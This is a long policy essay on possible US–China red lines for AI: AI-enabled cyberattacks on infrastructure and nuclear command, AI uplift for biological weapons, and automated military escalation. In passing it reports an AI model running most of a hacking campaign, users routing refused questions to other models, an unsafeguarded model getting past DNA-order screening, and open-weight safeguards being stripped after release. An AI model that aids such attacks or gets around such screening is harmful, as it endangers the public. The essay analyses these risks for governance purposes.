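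A ban specifically on AI-assisted spying would be even stranger. Investigators who find that an intruder has copied a ministry's files can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote the code. Intelligence agencies now use AI for translation, sorting and programming, as most large organisations do, and they would have to give it up based on a promise that nobody could check.

A rule about effects or targets avoids this problem, because a blackout is visible whoever wrote the code.

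If any form of access deserves its own red line, spying on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems has the best claim. These systems warn leaders of an attack and let them direct their nuclear forces. In a 2021 report from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, experts including a professor at the Chinese military's National Defense University thought a government might spy on NC3 systems defensively, to get early warning of an attack, but that the target would probably still react with deep alarm. An intruder who can read a launch order may also be able to block it.

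### The United Nations norm on infrastructure

China and the United States have already accepted a rule about attacks on critical infrastructure. Experts from 20 countries, including both of them and Russia, agreed on it by consensus in June 2015, after negotiations that began in July 2014. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes their talks as the most influential multilateral negotiations on rules for how states use information technology. The United States had pushed for the rule. Just Security reported that Washington proposed several norms for peacetime, and in May 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry called in Seoul for a broad consensus on the line between responsible and irresponsible behaviour.

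The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) sets out the norm that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure", where the infrastructure serves the public. The norm applies whether or not the activity uses AI, which avoids arguments about whether a model was involved.

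The norm also has large gaps. It is voluntary and covers only activity by a state that is "contrary to its obligations under international law". According to the report, norms are not meant to prohibit what international law otherwise permits. In a war, a power station that supplies a military base may be a lawful target, and the norm gives it no further protection. The report's opening summary omits the reference to international law, so a diplomat who reads only the summary will think the rule is stricter than it is.

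*The 2015 GGE Report*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations at the time, credited the United States with getting its preferred norms adopted but questioned what the infrastructure norm clarified, since each state classifies critical infrastructure differently. The GGE's experts had also recognized this problem and recommended that governments tell one another which kinds of infrastructure they consider critical.

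Governments have since repeated the commitment many times. In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, which a working group open to all UN members finished in July 2025, states reaffirmed the 2015 report and its 11 voluntary norms. A few months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged states to uphold the framework's authority "firmly". In an earlier submission, the ministry had asked for the political commitments to be turned into a legally binding instrument. The United States wrote much of the norm and China wants to make it legally binding, so a bilateral version ought to require few concessions from either country.

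Beijing's latest wording goes further than the norm. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July, states that "No country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means". The sentence does not mention international law or make an exception for war. Its examples of critical infrastructure include energy, transport, water and finance, which an American official could probably accept, but also "defense science, technology and industry". Few American commanders would agree to rule out cyberattacks on Chinese missile factories during a war over Taiwan. The two countries would be more likely to agree on a shorter list that covered only civilian services and applied only in peacetime.

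Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments identify protected categories of infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Xiao puts both ideas under the heading of misuse by non-state actors, which makes them easier to discuss because neither government has to admit to anything. However, a list that applied only to criminals would leave out the state-backed hackers who worry Washington most.

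### Volt Typhoon and China's reply

Those hackers have mostly not damaged anything. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, the National Security Agency and allied agencies reported that Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the targets did not fit ordinary espionage and that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

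They inferred this purpose from which systems the hackers entered and how they behaved there, which is weaker evidence than a captured order. Still, spending years inside a small water utility is hard to explain as intelligence gathering. CSIS attributes the campaign to military hackers and highlights different victims, American military installations overseas. It interprets the intrusions as a demonstration that China could sabotage American military capabilities. The 2015 norm would not protect a purely military network, since it covers only infrastructure that serves the public.

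China denies the charge. When an American delegate raised it at the UN in February 2025, Wang Lei, who coordinates cyber affairs at the Chinese foreign ministry, called it "baseless" and accused the United States of attacking Chinese telecommunications, finance and transport through two hacking groups. He cited Stuxnet as the first well-known cyber attack on another country's critical infrastructure. In the reply, which the ministry published in full as *Wang Lei Exercised Right to Reply in Response to US Remarks* (2025), Wang also asked whether the United States would promise the world that it had never pre-positioned itself in other countries' critical infrastructure.

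Jiang recounts a further accusation from October 2025, when China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's National Time Service Center since 2022. The centre keeps the country's standard time, on which banks, power grids and telephone networks depend.

The American charges are better documented in public than the Chinese ones. The American agencies published technical details that network owners around the world could use to look for the same intruders, while Wang named two groups at the UN and offered no evidence there. But Wang's question doesn't depend on whether the Chinese charges are true, because a ban on pre-positioning would bind American hackers too, and no American president has offered to give up the option of switching off an enemy's power in a war. Jiang reports that Chinese strategists fear two American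 practices could support wider attacks on China: "persistent engagement", which means operating continuously against opponents in their own networks, and "hunt-forward" missions, in which American teams search allies' networks for intruders.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* proposes a red line meant to cover intrusions like Volt Typhoon's but not espionage. The United States would declare that it will no longer tolerate access to systems that have "zero espionage value" and are useful only for harming civilians. The institute argues that the United States would not accept Chinese soldiers physically preparing to sabotage its infrastructure, so it should not accept hackers doing the equivalent. The red line would become mutual only if the United States accepted the same limit for itself.

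### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang, both members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Sisson wrote the American half and Jiang wrote the Chinese half. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

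Sisson proposes that in both the US and China, only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The worry is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under unauthorized control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether anyone had ordered it.

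Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, governments could use the same term to justify different amounts of autonomy.

Sisson and Jiang agree that no machine should attack a nuclear command system by itself. Sisson's rule is about who gives the order, so it allows a general to use AI against a power grid. Jiang's protections for energy and healthcare would forbid that attack if they also cover attacks that people order. In a brief published in May, Jiang had gone further on nuclear systems and suggested that the two countries explore a promise not to attack each other's AI systems within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at all, whether by hacking them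 or by corrupting the data they rely on.

Kahl has proposed another version, in which the US and China would pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command. Which attacks each rule would forbid depends on its wording.

| Rule for nuclear command systems | A person orders an attack that uses AI | An AI agent attacks by itself | People attack without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a human may start an AI-enabled attack (Sisson, September) | Allowed | Forbidden | Not covered |
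| No autonomous AI attack (Jiang, September) | Allowed | Forbidden | Not covered |
| No use of AI to interfere (Kahl) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |
| No attack on AI systems within NC3 (Jiang, May) | Forbidden if it hits an AI system | Forbidden if it hits an AI system | Forbidden if it hits an AI system |

An American official would probably find Sisson's rule the easiest to accept because it leaves a president every option. Jiang's stricter version would conflict with "left-of-launch", American planners' term for disabling an enemy's missiles before they take off by hacking or jamming the systems that control them. Jiang cites this strategy as a long-standing Chinese concern. To keep a promise not to interfere with Chinese nuclear command, the United States would have to give up at least part of the strategy, and Beijing could not verify that it had.

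The boundaries of NC3 are also unclear. Its networks may run through civilian satellites, ground stations and communication lines that also carry ordinary military traffic. A hacker who attacks such a satellite to blind conventional forces could accidentally cut off nuclear forces, and the country attacked might take this for the start of a nuclear strike. Jiang wants the two governments to explore how to recognise and avoid these shared nodes, but a full list of them would help the other side choose targets. A narrower promise not to touch systems that each government names would at least protect those systems, though it might suggest that all others were acceptable targets.

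Scholars also disagree on how dangerous such attacks are. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, finds contradictory assumptions throughout the literature. When nuclear and other systems share networks, some scholars expect the mutual dependence to make rivals more careful, while others think it could lead to accidental nuclear war. The case for a red line around nuclear command holds even if the pessimists overestimate that risk, because the worst outcome is a nuclear exchange and each government would give up relatively little by renouncing unsupervised attacks on nuclear command.

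### What it means for a human to start an attack

The rule that a person must start any consequential cyberattack would allow AI to do most of the work. In the campaign described in Anthropic's report, the largest publicly documented AI-run campaign of 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did nearly everything else. If the group had been sabotaging its targets instead of spying on them, the campaign would still have satisfied the rule, because a human started each attack.

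A government could meet it with less supervision than that. An officer might approve a list of 500 targets and let an agent choose among them over the following month. Another might order an agent to disrupt the enemy's ports if war broke out and let it judge whether war had begun. For the rule to be useful, Jiang's shared definition would need to specify whether one approval covers one target or many, how long the approval lasts, and whether the person giving it must know what the attack is likely to do.

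After a cyberattack shuts down a power station, an engineer there can establish that the controls failed and perhaps where the commands came from, but not whether an officer in another country approved the operation. The evidence for that would be in the attacker's logs, which neither military is likely to hand over. Detecting a breach of a rule requiring human approval would depend on spies, defectors or a confession.

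A US–China rule that AI agents must not attack unless ordered to may still be worth having, because without it a government caught in an attack could blame a faulty agent. Under the rule, an attack caused by a malfunction is a breach, and the government that deployed the agent has to answer for it. The victim then needs only to establish whose agent it was. That gives each military a reason to test its agents properly and to limit which networks they can enter.

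### Dormant access in a power grid

Suppose American engineers find that an intruder has had access to a regional electricity company's control network for three years. The intrusion has caused no disruption, and the evidence points to a Chinese military unit.

An intrusion into a power grid that has not damaged or impaired anything does not break the 2015 norm. The human-start rule doesn't apply either, since no attack has begun. China's July wording forbids sabotage, but arguably not preparation for it. Only the Institute for Security and Technology's line would cover the intrusion, and Beijing could dispute even that. The line's test is "zero espionage value", but almost every system has some. Grid records, for example, can show how much power a naval base or a data centre uses. A workable test might be whether the intruder had reached the equipment that controls the current, since access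 to it yields much less intelligence and allows much more damage.

The inequality in the previous section helps show how hard such a line would be to enforce. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 20% chance each year of finding the intruder. Over five years the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they can prove who was responsible in half of those cases, p, the probability of being caught and identified, is about 0.34. That exceeds the 0.25 required in the earlier example, where the gain from cheating was 10, so cheating would not be worthwhile. But a government that expects a war over Taiwan might value the access at 20, which would raise the required p to 0.5. A p of 0.34 would then be too low to deter it.

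Better AI models could help defenders find old intrusions and help intruders get back in after being removed. An AI agent left inside a network with standing orders would also blur the difference between pre-positioning and attack, because a human might have decided to attack years before the agent caused a blackout.

A government that discovers dormant access to its networks can remove it, publish its findings and protest without calling the access an attack. If such access counted as an attack, each side would have to respond to something both have probably done.

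### A spying tool that causes an outage

In another case, a Chinese intelligence service uses an AI agent to copy files from an American hospital group. The agent overloads an old server, causing an outage that nobody in Beijing wanted. The hospitals lose their appointment and laboratory systems for nine hours.

The 2015 norm is ambiguous about unintended impairment, because "intentionally" stands before "damages" and may not also apply to "otherwise impairs". An American lawyer could argue that the norm covers any impairment, intended or not, while a Chinese lawyer would answer that it covers only deliberate harm. Under Sisson's scheme, unintended impairment is an accidental disruption, one of the categories that Kahl wants the governments to define in advance.

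If the red line depends on intention, the spying government will always say the outage was an accident, and often nobody will be able to prove otherwise. A line that depends only on effects spares the two sides from arguing about motives and gives intelligence services a reason to keep error-prone tools out of hospitals. But then an honest mistake could set off the same response as a deliberate attack. Claude's invention of login details in 2025 suggests that AI agents make such mistakes more likely than older tools did. Xiao warns that, under strategic distrust, an unintended AI-enabled cyber action could easily look deliberate and lead to retaliation.

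The red line can cover accidental as well as deliberate outages, while the response depends on intention. Any outage above an agreed size in a protected sector would count as a breach and oblige the responsible government to stop the operation, help restore the service and explain what happened. Sanctions or more severe measures would follow only if it refused, or if the accidents kept recurring in places where they benefited that government. The agreement would not cover the spying itself, but the government would have to admit to espionage in order to explain the accident. It might do so privately through the incident channel, though officials who publicly deny espionage are not used to admitting it even there.

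### A defensive agent that strikes back

The last case can occur without an aggressor. A defensive AI system on one country's military network detects suspicious activity and responds automatically. The other country's systems register the response as an attack and retaliate before anyone has understood what happened. The Straits Times uses this example to explain Jiang's concern that automated exchanges could escalate too fast for people to step in.

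The risk a defensive AI agent poses to others depends on whose network it acts in. It can isolate an infected computer or block a connection in its own network without harming anyone else, and it has to do so within seconds to be useful. Requiring a person to approve each of these steps would weaken the defence without making the other side any safer. Disabling the source of an attack in someone else's network could harm bystanders, because attackers commonly route their traffic through other people's computers. The disabled machine may be in a clinic, or in a third country that has no part in the dispute.

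Sisson's rule would cover an automated counterattack only if it struck nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure, and if striking back counts as starting an attack. A military wanting to automate counterattacks could claim that the rule doesn't apply because the other side attacked first. The two governments could close this gap by requiring a person to approve any action that disrupts a system outside the defender's networks, regardless of who attacked first.

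"Own networks" is ambiguous because American hunt-forward teams work on allies' networks at the allies' invitation, and Beijing is suspicious of these missions. An agent that such a team left on an ally's network could end up defending it against China. The rule could treat a network as the defender's own if its owner has consented. The agent could then block an intruder there but would still need a person's approval before disabling a server in China.

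While defenders wait for human approval to counterattack, the attacker may copy more files or move to more machines. But defenders can limit most of that damage by disconnecting their own systems, so the counterattack can usually wait. If an attack targeted the nuclear command system, the people in charge would have the least time to decide and be most tempted to automate the counterattack, and a mistaken one would do the most harm.

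## Biological misuse of AI

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, already forbids them to make biological weapons, with or without AI. Article I bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A Chinese or American military laboratory that used an AI model to design such a weapon would break the treaty. A red line could add little to that ban beyond a promised response.

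The newer worry is that a model might help a terrorist or a lone individual make a weapon they could not make unaided. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prevent biological weapons on its own territory, including in a terrorist's laboratory. But the treaty does not specify which models companies may release, and a model published in one country can help someone in another. Bessent said in September that future talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

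### Why agreement looks easy

An epidemic started by a terrorist could kill people in both countries, and neither government would gain from it. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) therefore urged Washington to seek common ground with Beijing on keeping models from helping "bad actors" acquire biological or chemical weapons. Before the May summit, analysts quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* also listed AI-designed bioweapons among the fears that Trump and Xi shared.

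The two governments share the aim, but each has reasons to avoid the measures needed to achieve it. A government that stops its companies from releasing risky models gives up sales and influence, and a company that skips a biological test can release its model sooner. In the earlier inequality, G (the gain from cheating) is near zero for helping a terrorist but not for quietly relaxing the rules. Relaxing them is more tempting because the resulting harm might be years away or never happen.

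Suspicion is another obstacle. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on biological threats, argues that almost nothing about a user's intent can be inferred from their use of a biological tool. Paxton thinks China could see being locked out of powerful American AI as a threat and become more suspicious of American intentions on bioweapons. This conjecture is based on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on how leaders misread each other. If it is right, an American restriction meant to keep biological knowledge from terrorists could make Beijing more worried about an American weapons programme.

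### Two trials with novices

Uplift is how much more successful a person is at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools. Two studies published in February 2026 measured it for novices, one using computer tasks and the other in a laboratory. Their results were very different.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on hard questions and design problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use either several leading models or only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

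The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so more skilled users might have gained more. But all the work took place at computers, and someone who correctly answers a question about a laboratory procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that practical skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their research organisation, Active Site, brought 153 novices into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. The staff assessing the results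 did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help more with particular steps. For example, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

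The trial does not show that models are harmless. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it tested only beginners. A trained biologist is better at spotting a model's mistakes, so might gain more from its advice. The models it tested are now more than a year out of date.

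### What developers and testers have found since

In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored higher than any of the human experts on all four tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, examined the model with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. Its scientists judged that the model gave experts meaningful help on sensitive tasks, although they still had to correct its poor judgment. Because this was a specialist assessment rather than a controlled trial, it provides no uplift figure to compare with Active Site's.

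Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its current models, so it restricted many biological questions on Claude Fable 5. Its tests no longer rule out that Fable 5 could help someone make a weapon, though Anthropic has not found that it can.

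The same document describes five cases of researchers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, a reseller served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and used a competitor's model for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

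These cases show that people refused by one model will look for another, so the strictest company's safeguards protect much less if other companies do not match them. The cases don't show how often terrorists seek such help. NTI mentions another incident, reported by Google, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon.

Refusals are easier to measure than uplift. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a 2026 evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making bioweapons. The American model GPT-5.6 Sol also had gaps, refusing 66% of high-risk prompts in SecureBio's test, while the best models refused more than 90%. The two evaluations may not have asked the same questions, so the results can't be used to rank Kimi against GPT-5.6. A refusal rate also doesn't measure how useful a model's answers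 are when it does respond.

In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its general models can also design proteins, a task that biologists had usually given to specialised software. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then chose the chemical sequences for those shapes and helped select which candidates to make. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached.

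The result shows biological ability, but not an ability to make weapons. The targets were medical, professionals did the laboratory work, and a protein that attaches to a target would need much more development to become a drug or a toxin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* acknowledges the models are still weak at predicting a complete protein structure. Some scientists suspect the models are partly reproducing their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

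### What the two governments could write down

The commitments below would be made between governments. A company can test its own model, but only a government can promise another government that the company will do so.

| Possible commitment | Who must act | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|---|
| No release of models that give serious uplift | Companies, under a duty set by their government | The abilities of a released model, but not of one kept private |
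| Common tests before release | Companies run the tests or admit testers; governments agree on the method | Reported results, which it can check once the model is public |
| Shared danger thresholds | Both governments set them; companies apply them | The wording, and whether released models appear to exceed them |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers, under national rules | The rules, and the results of any agreed test orders |
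| Notice of suspected misuse | Companies report to their government, which passes on a warning | Warnings it receives, but not those withheld |

A pledge on releases would be easier for Washington to check than for Beijing. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American scientists can test the model on their own computers. The American and British governments have already jointly tested one Chinese model, though for hacking rather than biology, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Chinese officials cannot test an American model that only approved American users may access. They would need to rely on results from Washington or on an outside tester that both governments trusted.

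Secrecy on both sides is an obstacle to common tests. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, notes that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and do not have to publish the results. In a June executive order, Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for testing models. Classification keeps dangerous questions from spreading but also makes the tests difficult to share with China.

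Beijing has some of the powers it would need. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that companies offering AI services to the Chinese public may have to pass security assessments before launch, and that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. Newer Chinese guidance also recommends that developers check safety during training, but it isn't binding. The two governments could compare testing methods, such as how testers remove a model's safeguards and which experts they use as a baseline, without sharing their most sensitive test questions.

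The two February trials show why shared thresholds would be harder to settle. Suppose the governments agreed that a model gives serious uplift if it doubles a novice's chance of success. The models of 2025 would have easily crossed that threshold on Zhang's computer tasks, but Active Site did not find that they crossed it in the laboratory. Even a good laboratory trial might miss a doubling if it is too small. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model and 13.2% succeed with one, a standard calculation suggests that a trial needs about 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Active Site had 153, and its trial took eight weeks. Testing every new model this way would be slow and expensive, so officials would probably have to use computer tests as an early warning and accept some false alarms.

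Screening DNA orders can help prevent misuse regardless of which AI model someone used. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, which can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. This might still stop someone who has obtained harmful advice from an open-weight model. Each government would need to require its suppliers to screen orders, and the two could agree to place occasional harmless test orders with each other's companies. These tests would expose far less than inspecting a data centre or a military laboratory.

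AI could also weaken the screening. In SecureBio's evaluation, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards usually found a way past one commercial screening program. The method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for release refused the task. Still, a screening agreement would need regular updates as models improved, and it would leave a gap if suppliers in other countries did not screen.

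Warnings about suspected misuse would depend on companies noticing it and on a government being willing to tell its rival. If Anthropic found a lone student in China planning an attack, Washington would have good reason to alert Beijing. But if the user worked at a state laboratory, a warning might reveal to the people under suspicion that the Americans were watching. Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities but withheld the countries and institutions from the public, partly because naming working scientists could expose them to harm. A commitment to warn only about suspects acting without government support would be easier to honour, though officials could not always tell who those suspects were.

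### The Biological Weapons Convention in practice

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto an investigation. Russia filed such a complaint in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, and the proposal failed. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) describes Russia's campaign about the laboratories as disinformation.

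Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began negotiating a legally binding protocol in the 1990s to strengthen the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks stopped. In 2022 members set up a working group to try again on several issues, including verification. The group works by consensus, so one objection can block a text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the second day of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of the draft report. Among other things, they still disagreed about how members should make decisions, and the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification.

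The United States and China also disagreed about the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of voluntary principles for the responsible conduct of scientists. Academics at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University developed them with a global network of science academies in 2021. China first wanted the working group's report to "endorse" the guidelines, then asked that it at least "acknowledge" them. The American delegation proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them, even though American academics had helped write them. Shared principles alone therefore won't make a biological agreement easy.

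In September 2025 Trump seemed to reverse the long American resistance to verification. He told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment commentary described the proposal as an opportunity and noted that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

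The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) recounts how little follow-up there was. The White House published no plan, and the American delegation submitted no working paper to the members' meetings that December. Instead, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested using AI to help governments complete their annual declarations, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. He addressed verification in the last paragraph of the speech, without mentioning AI.

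Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification system that the convention's members have not agreed to, but could help them collect and compare information. For example, an AI program might detect that a laboratory's published research does not match its government's declaration. Someone would still need the right to visit the laboratory and find out why.

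The working group meets again on 7–11 December, before the members' annual meeting on 14–16 December and a review conference in 2027. Although the convention has no inspections, CBW Events credits it with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. That supports stating a shared prohibition even when verification is weak. It is less reassuring for AI models, because thousands of people could misuse one without any government deciding to break a promise.

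### A defensive research programme

A Chinese state laboratory could ask an American model how a virus might become more dangerous, saying it wants to prepare a vaccine. The Biological Weapons Convention allows protective research, but similar experiments could also help develop a weapon. One grant application described by Anthropic appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute, and it was impossible to tell from the application alone how the institute would use the results. Claude's safety filter blocked the requests.

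Even the researchers may not know whether their work serves weapons development. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An honest explanation from a Chinese or American virologist therefore might not settle the other government's doubts.

A red line could cover only AI help for non-state actors and leave government programmes to the Biological Weapons Convention. The two governments would then avoid arguing over every vaccine project, but each might suspect the other of using the exemption to hide weapons work. They could reduce that suspicion by declaring which laboratories use advanced AI models for research on dangerous pathogens.

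Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Beijing could vouch for Chinese laboratories, but an American company would probably not consider that enough. Laboratories that were refused access would then have more reason to use Chinese open-weight models, which the American company cannot control.

### A specialised biological model

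If a university released a small model that predicts how changes to a virus would affect its behaviour, a rule aimed at the largest AI models might not cover it. Testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests would also make little sense, because it cannot chat or write instructions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that tools for predicting the properties of pathogens are a fairly small category but particularly relevant to biosecurity. According to NTI, many developers of biological models have done less about misuse than the leading AI companies. NTI has developed a method for screening the requests people make to protein-design tools.

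The model may also be more dangerous when an AI agent can operate it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that such combinations may have abilities that testers would miss by examining each part separately. A useful agreement would therefore require testing general models with the specialised tools that a user could realistically give them.

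Keeping the university's specialised model private might not be enough either, because a capable AI agent might reproduce much of its performance from a detailed published paper. When SecureBio asked AI agents to rebuild published biological tools from the papers describing them, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

### A safeguard removed after release

In the last case, a company tests an open-weight model, finds that it refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and releases it. A week later, someone in another country publishes an altered copy that refuses almost none. The company has kept its pledge about refusals, but the model is now available without the protection the pledge was meant to provide.

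For open-weight models, the test should therefore measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included such a version of the model. If an open-weight model stays below the agreed threshold in this kind of test, the company has kept its promise even if a stranger later alters the model. If the company tests only whether the model refuses harmful requests, its government must answer for an inadequate test, because the alteration was foreseeable.

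A company that keeps a model on its own computers could also weaken the safeguards after the model passes the test, perhaps because customers complain about too many refusals. The other government might not notice unless it tested the model again. The pledge would need to cover later changes as well as the first release, and require the company to repeat the biological tests before relaxing a safeguard.

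## Keeping humans in charge of military escalation

Each government could keep a red line on military escalation by giving orders to its own officers, whereas a line on biological misuse has to restrain people whom neither government controls. Military escalation is also the only one of the five areas in which American and Chinese leaders have put a limit on AI in writing, in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

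Triolo's heading, autonomous military escalation, is much wider and also covers conventional fighting. Each military wants to act faster than the other, which gives both a reason to hand more decisions to machines.

### How a clash could widen

Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: something starts it, a machine acts, the action has effects, and the victim responds. The response can start the next round. An imaginary encounter near Taiwan illustrates how automation might keep this cycle going.

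American software combines satellite images, radar and radio signals, and reports within seconds that Chinese missile launchers have left their bases. Chinese software reports just as quickly that American ships have changed course. Each commander learns of the other's move sooner, but also knows that the other side can now react sooner, so neither feels there is time to check the reports.

The American software then recommends a response, perhaps jamming the launchers' radar. An officer can ask for more evidence, but if the recommendation is right, a ship and its crew may be lost because of the delay. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. To prevent this, Liao wants clear limits that reserve certain decisions for humans. Liao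 also said China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries.

If both sides automate their responses, their systems will start responding to each other. Suppose each response is 1.2 times as forceful as the last, because each side adds a little for safety. If machines take 30 seconds per response, they complete 20 in ten minutes, and the last is about 38 times as forceful as the first move (1.2 to the power of 20). If officers take five minutes per response, they complete only two, and the second is 1.44 times as forceful. If each response were instead 0.8 times as forceful as the last, the exchange would fade, and automation would make it fade sooner. These figures are invented, but they suggest that speed is dangerous mainly when each side's rules lead it to respond with more force than it met.

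A malfunction could set off the same sequence. Sisson lists model errors that engineers can identify, model errors they cannot, and natural interference that distorts a signal. If a Chinese drone fired for any of these reasons, an American crew could see the missile but not the fault that caused the launch, and might reasonably assume that somebody had ordered it.

Nobody has documented a war that started this way, and Liao acknowledges that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could trigger one are still lacking. Better sensing could also calm a crisis, for instance by showing a president that a feared attack is not coming. AI's effect on escalation depends a lot on which task a military automates.

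### Weapons, advice and nuclear command

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons need not be sophisticated. Since around 1980, American warships have carried guns that can track and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves.

AI decision-support systems advise people but do not fire weapons. The software might find a missile launcher in satellite images, rank it among hundreds of possible targets, or suggest which aircraft to send. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, describes plans for a network of AI agents that would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgment central to targeting. A ban on autonomous weapons would not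 cover this network, even though a general who trusts a mistaken report from it could start a larger fight than any single drone could.

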